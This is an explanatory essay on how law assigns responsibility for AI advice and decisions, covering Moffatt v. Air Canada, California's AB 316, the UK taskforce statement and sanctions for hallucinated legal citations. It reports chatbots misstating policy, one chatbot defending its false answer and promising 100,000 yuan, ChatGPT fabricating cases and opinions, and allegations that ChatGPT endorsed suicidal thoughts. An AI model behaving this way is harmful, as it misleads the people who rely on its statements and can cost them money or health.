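# Keeping a human answerable for AI advice and decisions: how laws assign, record and enforce responsibility

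## What it means for a person to answer for an AI's output

Companies, professionals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise customers, draft legal documents, screen job applicants, score borrowers and check benefit claims. Some of the output is wrong, and people can lose money, work or medical treatment as a result. A computer program cannot pay compensation, appear before a tribunal or lose a licence, so legislators, courts and regulators have had to decide which person or organisation must answer for its output. Their measures include duties on the companies that build and use AI, rights to a decision by a human being, compulsory records, and rules that make one senior manager answerable for a whole area of business. These measures draw on ideas about responsibility that philosophers and political scientists developed for human organisations and later adapted to computers.

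### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a baker applies to her bank for a loan to replace an oven. The bank's scoring system, which it bought from a software company, rates her application as high-risk and recommends refusal. A loan officer spends two minutes on the file, because her manager expects her to clear two hundred a day, and accepts the recommendation. The baker gets a letter of refusal. The score was wrong because the system treated a debt she had paid off two years earlier as unpaid.

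The software company is the *developer*, the party that builds an AI system or puts it on the market ("provider" in the EU's AI Act). The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses the system in dealing with others. The baker is the *affected person*. Two employees stand between the bank as a company and the baker: the officer, whose click made the refusal official, and the manager, who set the pace of work.

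Asking which of them is responsible raises several questions at once. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union institutions, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question the actor and pass judgement. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a superior. Bovens uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

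*Blame* is a moral judgement on a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts share: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. The loan officer helped to cause the refusal. She could hardly have known about the error, since her screen showed a score but no reasons. It is also doubtful that she acted freely if the manager counts every departure from the recommendation against her.

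*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A court can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake, and a company can often discharge it by paying without giving an explanation. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warned that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer. In the baker's case, liability and blame could easily fall on different parties. The bank might owe her money although no employee deserves blame, while the software company might owe her nothing despite deserving a good deal of blame.

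Responsibility can also be visible without being enforceable. Suppose the refusal letter names a "customer decisions contact". When the baker rings him, he can read out her score, but he cannot change it, reopen the file or tell her who could. For Bovens, this kind of openness lays the groundwork for accountability but is not accountability itself, because no forum scrutinises the actor and no consequences can follow.

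The opposite defect, which is harder to notice, is a right to sue without access to the evidence. The baker may have a valid claim, but she has to prove that an error by the bank or the software company caused the refusal, and they hold the score, the data behind it and the log of the officer's two minutes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that citizens' groups objected to a draft EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, because they thought it protected commercial secrets and left claimants with the burden of proving causation.

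### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and gave four reasons. The best known is the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that those nearest to a harm often did not make the decisions behind it. The other three are that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, organisations blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in the licence.

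*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. One group defines the task and picks the data. Another chooses a type of model, perhaps one that a different company has already trained. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose, and another team monitors the model in use. The baker's phantom debt could have entered at almost any of these points, or in the bank's records before the software company saw them.

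Machine learning has also made the old excuse that bugs are inevitable more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as one of the errors they predicted. A bank can say the same when it wrongly refuses a baker a loan. The prediction may be correct, but it doesn't explain to her why the bank let the error stand in her case.

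The standard real example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators found software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

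Organisations had this trouble long before they had computers, and Bovens sets out four ways in which a forum can deal with it:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, and so avoid having to find out which employee did what.
- It can start at the top and make the head answer for everyone below.
- It can pick any member and make that person answer for the whole, which is quick and mostly unfair.
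- It can judge each individual by his or her own contribution.

Bovens considers judging people individually by far the most morally adequate approach. It also requires the most evidence, so in the baker's case it would be much easier to hold the bank responsible as a company. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the evidence, at least when the harm comes from a ready-made component, because they regard tracing such harm as a technical problem that engineers can work on.

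### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, somebody is at fault, and an investigator with good enough records could identify them. Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that when machines learn, there may be nobody at fault.

The argument starts from the premise that people can justly answer only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator relies on that specification and is responsible for what happens when the machine follows it, while the manufacturer is responsible when the machine does not. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible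 if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this division. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it must make some errors to work, and these cannot count as defects. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give these machines up. He concludes that society faces a *responsibility gap*, in which harm occurs but nobody had enough control to be justly held answerable for it.

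The bank's scoring system is a milder case than the lift if it stays fixed once installed. Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. An engineer can read and correct the written rules of an expert system, but can only test a neural network from outside, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights. A network that keeps learning may change before the test is over. The size of the gap therefore depends on which design people choose.

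The main reply to Matthias is that computers do nothing unless people design, test, install and instruct them. The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes this point, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and adds that treating computers as independent agents draws attention away from those people. The software company chose to sell a model of this kind, and the bank chose to use it on loan applications and to allow two minutes a file. Neither controlled the baker's score, but they did control whether such scores would settle applications like hers and what she could do about a wrong one. Matthias grants part of this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers.

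That reply does not cover every case. A person can take a reasonable risk, with every care, and still be unlucky, and then no one is at fault for the choice that led to the harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* and separate answering from fault. They write about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and argue that the person who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the loan case, the bank would owe the baker an answer even if all its employees behaved sensibly.

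Matthias argues that a person can be blamed or held liable for a particular outcome only if they controlled it. This claim is plausible for blame but much weaker for liability, because the law already makes employers pay for mistakes they could neither foresee nor prevent.

### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

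One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed suddenly to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Under its certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it handed control to the pilots in the prescribed way, which left them as the only component that could have failed.

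Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking away from the road, but Elish argues that the job was designed around a task people do badly, watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant.

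One exception to this pattern is the Therac-25 case, where the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry had taken place before the public heard of the accidents, and because the technician could detect the malfunction only from patients' complaints of pain. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the American press coverage of them. It concerns public perceptions of fault and does not show how often courts follow them.

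In the bank, the loan officer is in the crumple zone. If the baker complains, the manager can reply that a trained member of staff reviewed the application and approved the refusal. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also lose out when nothing goes wrong, because they quietly correct the system's errors and the system gets the credit for reliability.

### When a human review counts

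*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. The slide states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. An organisation can formally follow this rule by letting the system recommend and an employee decide, but the employee may not really be making the decision.

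One obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. (The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term more widely, for trusting machines too little as well as too much.) The best-known illustration is from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf with 290 people on board after mistaking it for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed that its advanced Aegis tracking system gave its crew information they lacked. Experimenters have since measured the bias.

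The other obstacle is the way organisations set up the work. *Meaningful human review* is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The loan officer may well be competent, but her screen does not show the old debt, and two minutes would not be enough to check it. Her authority depends on what happens to officers who overrule the score. Wilson and colleagues similarly propose testing any claim that there is a "human in the loop" by checking what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that official policies of human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

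A *solely automated decision* is one made without meaningful human involvement, even if a person of any job title clicked to approve it. Some legal protections cover only these decisions, which gives companies an incentive to have an employee click to approve them.

### Five questions

Bovens asks of any accountability arrangement who must give an account, to whom, about what and why. Cooper and colleagues ask similar questions about algorithms. When many people contribute to an AI's output and evidence is missing, it also matters in practice how an outsider finds the responsible party and what that party has written down. For the law on AI, these points become five questions.

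1. **Who answers?** It may be the developer, the deployer, a manager or the professional who signed. In the baker's case the bank is the obvious candidate, though it may want to pass part of the bill to the software company.
2. **How does anyone identify that party?** A statute can fix the role in advance, or a public register or the refusal letter can give a name. Failing that, the baker has to work out for herself who built the system and who relied on it.
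3. **What does the record contain?** A log with a time and a click proves that an officer was present. To show whether she reviewed anything, it would also need the data behind the score, what appeared on her screen, and how often she and her colleagues overrule it.
4. **Who can enforce the duty?** The baker might do so in court, at her own expense, or a regulator might act on behalf of everyone whom the same error has affected.
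5. **With what sanction?** The range runs from an order to decide again, through damages and fines, to a ban from the profession. A bank that risks no more than a letter of complaint has little reason to give its officers a third minute.

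## Chatbots that misinform customers: Air Canada and California's ban on blaming the AI

Unlike the baker, who never saw the data behind her score, a customer who gets wrong information from a company's chatbot can read it and save a copy. The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, had saved one.

### The bereavement fare

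Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the reply, which Moffatt kept as a screenshot, a passenger who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept claims after travel.

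Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. No evidence suggests that they discussed claiming the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

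The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot, not me*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on written submissions. He treated the complaint as a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, a civil wrong. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

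Most of the case was straightforward, because Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, its own webpage contradicted the chatbot, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

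Press reports often attribute the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline, but Rivers wrote it. Air Canada's own argument was in a way stranger, since companies routinely answer for what their human agents and employees tell customers.

The finding of negligence rests on little evidence. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and the decision does not discuss how anyone had tested it. Rivers concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care because it could not explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He came close to inferring carelessness from the contradiction between the page and the chatbot alone. A court might not do the same in a larger claim with lawyers on both sides and evidence of careful testing. The decision also does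 not settle whether contract terms could protect a company. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its terms of carriage, but failed to produce the relevant part.

The airline's silence also helped Moffatt on the amount. Air Canada knew what its bereavement fare would have been and produced no evidence of it, so Rivers accepted the $380 from the telephone call. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, $812.02 in all. (The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, where the decision has $1,630.36, so a slip in addition seems to have cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

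Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases, which had held people liable for automated tools that followed pre-programmed rules. The ruling is a small-claims decision and binds no higher court, but it came to the California legislature's attention.

### One defence removed in California

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives Air Canada as its example of a company that tried to blame its AI. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill was meant to rule it out before anyone did, and the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) therefore calls the bill "largely preemptive". It became section 1714.46 of the Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026.

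Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers developers, deployers and companies that adapt someone else's model. In the baker's case, it would apply to both the software company and the bank.

The legislators were worried about a rule of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under this rule, a careless person can escape liability if an independent event breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury. Section 1714.46 stops a company from arguing that its own software was such an event on the grounds that the system made its own decision after release.

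The law still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. An earlier version did not list these defences. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a court might read that version as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and amendments of 2 September 2025 added the list. TechNet also warned that the bill could create *strict liability*, meaning liability without fault, but the amended text gives that warning little support.

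The Assembly's analysis gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. The company skips recommended safety checks to save money, and it hasn't tested the software well enough to know how it handles construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian must still prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The company can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, and if a court agrees, the pedestrian's damages shrink in proportion to the carmaker's fault. But the company cannot argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause.

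The statute has much less effect if the company ran every recommended test and the software then failed in a way that no engineer had seen before. The company can argue that it took reasonable care, and so breached no duty, and that nobody could have foreseen the injury. But the failure may have been unforeseeable because the system learned its behaviour from data and no engineer wrote it. An expert witness could therefore use the same evidence to support "we could not have predicted this", which the statute allows, and "the AI did it by itself", which it forbids. Judges will have to separate the two, although the section does not define "autonomously".

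Whether a company can defend itself by calling the harm unforeseeable will depend a lot on how narrowly a court describes that harm. Nobody at Air Canada could have predicted the exact sentence that Moffatt read, but anyone who puts a chatbot on a customer-service page can foresee that it will sometimes get the refund policy wrong. If foreseeing that kind of mistake is enough, the defence will fail in most cases like Moffatt's. It should also fail for developers who publish an error rate, such as the makers of the skin-cancer detector that Cooper and colleagues imagined, because a company that predicts its system will miss six tumours in a hundred cannot easily call a missed tumour unforeseeable.

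AB 316 changes little when nobody could have foreseen the harm. In Matthias's example, the lift manufacturer could no longer blame the lift, but the executive stranded on the 34th floor would still have to prove that somebody had been careless, and nobody had been. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, admitted to the committee that the bill did nothing to make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

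No court is yet known to have applied section 1714.46, but cases against OpenAI in San Francisco could provide an early test. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, so a jury may have to consider how far OpenAI could have foreseen what its model would tell a user in distress.

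### English law without a statute

England and Wales have no equivalent of AB 316 and very few relevant cases. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of how existing law applies to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody intended.

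The taskforce's legal statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, so a judge may disagree with any of it. It is still likely to influence judges, who have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

**False statements.** Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, observes that the law of misrepresentation developed around human intention and agency, and a chatbot has no legal personality. The taskforce therefore starts by asking whose statement the output was. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's answer. A business that puts a chatbot on its website may well represent that the chatbot has its authority, and a court would probably treat the output as the business's own statement. Someone who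 merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without vouching for it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The company that built the underlying model is unlikely to be treated as having made a statement to the customer.

On this approach, an English court would also have treated Air Canada as the maker of the statement. Moffatt would then have had to prove carelessness, and the taskforce's test for that is more demanding than Rivers's. It looks for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, which a customer knows nothing about.

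An English court could help such a customer when a company's failure to keep records has made the cause of the harm uncertain. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the court could draw inferences against the company or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Rivers did something similar when Air Canada failed to produce its fare. This possibility gives a deployer a reason to keep its test results even when no regulator requires it.

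A&O Shearman also advises deployers to label chatbot output as AI-generated and possibly inaccurate, because a clear disclaimer makes a court less likely to treat the statement as the deployer's. This may be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but much less so for an airline that invites passengers to ask its chatbot about refunds, because the airline wrote the refund policy and can check the chatbot's answers against it.

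*Vicarious liability* is the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the rule applies only to the wrongs of another legal person. An employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Some duties are *non-delegable*, meaning that whoever owes them remains liable after handing the work to someone else. A hospital owes its patients such a duty. If a National Health Service (NHS) trust uses another company's diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses how much the trust's position will depend on the indemnities in its purchase contract.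 Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this analysis only after public consultation. A non-delegable duty gives the patient a much stronger claim than Moffatt would have, because the patient need not show that the hospital was careless.

Professionals such as doctors, lawyers and architects must show the skill and care of a competent member of their profession, with or without AI. The taskforce expects that a professional could be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate a new tool or leaving its output without human oversight. More controversially, it thinks that failing to use AI could also be negligent if a competent colleague would have used it. It gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a patient's cancer. As such tools improve, professionals may have to justify ignoring them as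 well as relying on them.

**Developers of general-purpose models.** The more specialised a product is, the easier it is to say what its developer should have foreseen. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known the tool made errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. Customers can use a general-purpose model in thousands of ways, and its developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee. The taskforce compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes with its knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage.

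A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model may therefore be liable to the public but have no right under its contract to recover its losses from the model's developer.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also concedes that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law. These views are compatible because when a system acts alone, there is no careless user to blame, so attention shifts to the developer, but it is also harder to prove what the developer did wrong.

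### Liability without fault, and a refusal in Hangzhou

A New Jersey bill would spare injured users that problem. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes how Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using them does not injure anyone. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers both customer-service and general-purpose chatbots, and applies to businesses that distribute them as well as those that develop them. Users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs, and breaches of the bill's specific requirements could bring penalties of $5,000 each.

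A5607 is a pending bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, one Assembly committee approved it on 19 October, and in mid-November it was waiting for the Appropriations Committee to act. To become law, it would still need the votes of both chambers and the governor's signature. A similar Illinois bill, *HB5044*, went back to the House Rules Committee in March.

NetChoice (2026), an industry association, testified against the Illinois bill, arguing that existing laws on fraud and negligence are enough and that a chatbot is unlike a defective brake pad because its outputs change with context and nobody can fully predict them. This unpredictability can also be a reason to hold the provider liable, since customers can't predict the outputs either, while the provider at least chooses whether to offer the product and can insure itself. A stronger objection is that a provider with hundreds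 of millions of users would be answerable for an enormous range of conversations, including many in which the user had been far more careless than the company.

It is also unclear how much A5607 would help someone in Moffatt's position. Product liability has traditionally dealt with bodily injury and property damage, and an overpaid air fare is neither. A New York bill, BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025), is more relevant because it would impose liability for misleading chatbot information that causes financial loss. It has been in committee since January 2026.

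In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result. The plaintiff, a man surnamed Liang, used a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 to look up a university for his sibling's application, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it generated replies defending the information, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

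The court rejected the claim. According to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, it reasoned that the AI lacks "civil subject status", the standing to have rights and obligations. The chatbot could not bind itself, and Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the company had not authorised it to make binding promises. The judges treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault and actual harm from the false information. MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026) reports that they found no fault by the company, and Digital Watch reports that they saw no demonstrable harm. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Neither side appealed.

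One could accept both the Hangzhou and British Columbia results. Moffatt spent money because Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own policy. The chatbot Liang used was wrong about a university that its developer had nothing to do with, and he could not show that the mistake caused him any loss. The two cases also differ fairly clearly on the English taskforce's question of whether a business had presented the chatbot as speaking for it. Hangzhou does conflict with New Jersey over whether someone who was harmed must prove that the developer was at fault.

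### Is the chatbot the company's agent?

In law, an *agent* is someone who acts for another party, the principal, and whose words can bind that principal. Air Canada put its chatbot in this category by listing it alongside its servants and representatives. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website. The company can be liable under either view, but what the customer has to prove differs.

The best argument for treating the chatbot as an agent is that a company could otherwise reduce its legal exposure by replacing staff with software that makes the same mistakes. If a call-centre employee had carelessly misread the refund policy to Moffatt, the airline would have been liable however well it had trained the employee. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, then on the taskforce's analysis there is no vicarious liability, and the customer must show that the airline itself was careless in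 designing, testing or deploying the software. Treating the chatbot as an agent also fits how customers see the matter. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, says that a customer with bad advice doesn't care whether a person or a model gave it.

Agency law also has a useful limit. A principal is bound by what its agent appears, to a reasonable outsider, to have authority to say. A passenger can reasonably assume that an airline's chatbot is authorized to explain the airline's refund rules, but hardly anyone could reasonably think a chatbot has authority to promise 100,000 yuan if it gets the location of a campus wrong.

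That limit is also where the trouble starts. If a chatbot is an agent, the company gains an argument that it could never make about a webpage, namely that the agent exceeded its authority. A customer who loses on that point against a human agent may at least be able to sue the agent. A chatbot has no money and cannot be a defendant, so the customer would be left with nobody. The California committee quoted a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who fears that granting AI legal personality would let those who profit from it avoid liability. (The objection has no force against the claim, familiar from American hiring cases, that a software vendor is the employer's agent, because a vendor is a company and can pay.)

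Treating a chatbot as an agent also fits badly with negligence. A court can ask whether an employee took reasonable care over an answer, but this question does not work for a chatbot, which does not exercise care. The court would have to judge the chatbot's output against what a competent employee would have told the customer.

A court or legislature could apply that standard without treating the chatbot as an agent or giving it any legal status. It could treat whatever a company's chatbot tells customers about the company's own business as the company's own statement, and judge it as if an employee had made it. The taskforce adopts part of this approach, since it attributes the statement to the company but still looks for careless design or testing. Rivers adopted nearly all of it. The difference would matter most for mistakes that careful testing would not have caught. An airline can spread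 a $650 loss from such a mistake across its fares much more easily than a bereaved passenger can find the money.

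## Lawyers who file invented citations

Nobody at Air Canada had signed the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal had to decide whose statement it was. Court filings rarely raise that question, because a lawyer must sign them and is then responsible for their contents, no matter who or what drafted them. Since 2023, judges have applied this old principle to lawyers who cited cases that an AI system had made up. Such inventions are called *hallucinations*.

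### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In American federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies this principle. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. The signer certifies that the document has no improper purpose such as delay, that its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. An argument that rests on an invented precedent does not meet the last requirement.

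The signer vouches for all this only to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Judges apply an objective test, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a citation was real but never looked it up is still in breach. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the time available and how far the lawyer had to rely on the client for facts. A lawyer with one day to file may have to take the client's word about a car accident, but that allowance hardly helps a lawyer who didn't check a citation, since anyone can look up a published case in minutes.

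An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge can also act alone by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", meaning explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The penalty may be a reprimand, a fine or the other side's legal fees, and the lawyer's firm normally shares it. The rule limits the penalty to what is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from doing the same. Appeal courts have separate rules that also let them suspend or disbar lawyers from appearing before them.

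The signing lawyer is much better placed to catch and correct an error than the loan officer in the baker's case, whose screen did not show the old debt. A lawyer can look up the cited case, has the training to understand it and can delete the citation. Signing is therefore unlikely to make a competent lawyer a moral crumple zone, at least for citations.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case began as a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss it. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because their legal research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, the reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The lawyer who did the research was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague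 signed the reply, but did not check it.

When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two men stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Castel had raised the matter himself, so the lawyers did not get the usual 21 days to withdraw their filing. In that situation, the federal appeal court for New York required him to find bad faith before he could sanction them. He found it in what he called "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first objected.

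### The duty to the court in England

English lawyers have no exact counterpart to Rule 11, but their professional codes impose a similar duty. They must not mislead the court or put forward arguments that are not properly arguable, as explained in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that reviews the civil courts of England and Wales. A judge can rebuke a lawyer in public, make the lawyer pay costs personally, strike out the case, start proceedings for contempt of court or refer the matter to the police. For penalties that affect a lawyer's right to practise, the judge refers barristers to the Bar Standards Board and solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. (A client who loses money may separately sue for professional negligence.)

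The High Court set out these powers in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025, when Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless man challenging the council. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the solicitors on her side dismissed the problem as cosmetic. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

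The barrister denied using AI to find the cases. Sharp reasoned that the barrister had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement, and that either would be contempt. The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision. They referred her to her regulator and warned that other lawyers should not expect the same leniency.

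The second case was a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The solicitor admitted this and apologised. The judges found no contempt because he had not known the cases were false, but they still referred him to his regulator.

### The sanctions of 2026

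An American appeal in February 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), shows how much work a judge may have to do to find out where a false citation came from. A trial judge in Texas had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' fees for suing without a minimal investigation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set that order aside. But the judges found 16 invented quotations, several of them about when a court may punish lawyers, and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief that Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, had signed.

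When the court ordered her to explain, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent more specific questions. She then named several legal websites, but the judges checked the case summaries on them and did not find the false wording. She also admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, which the judges did not believe either. They fined her $2,500, and Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

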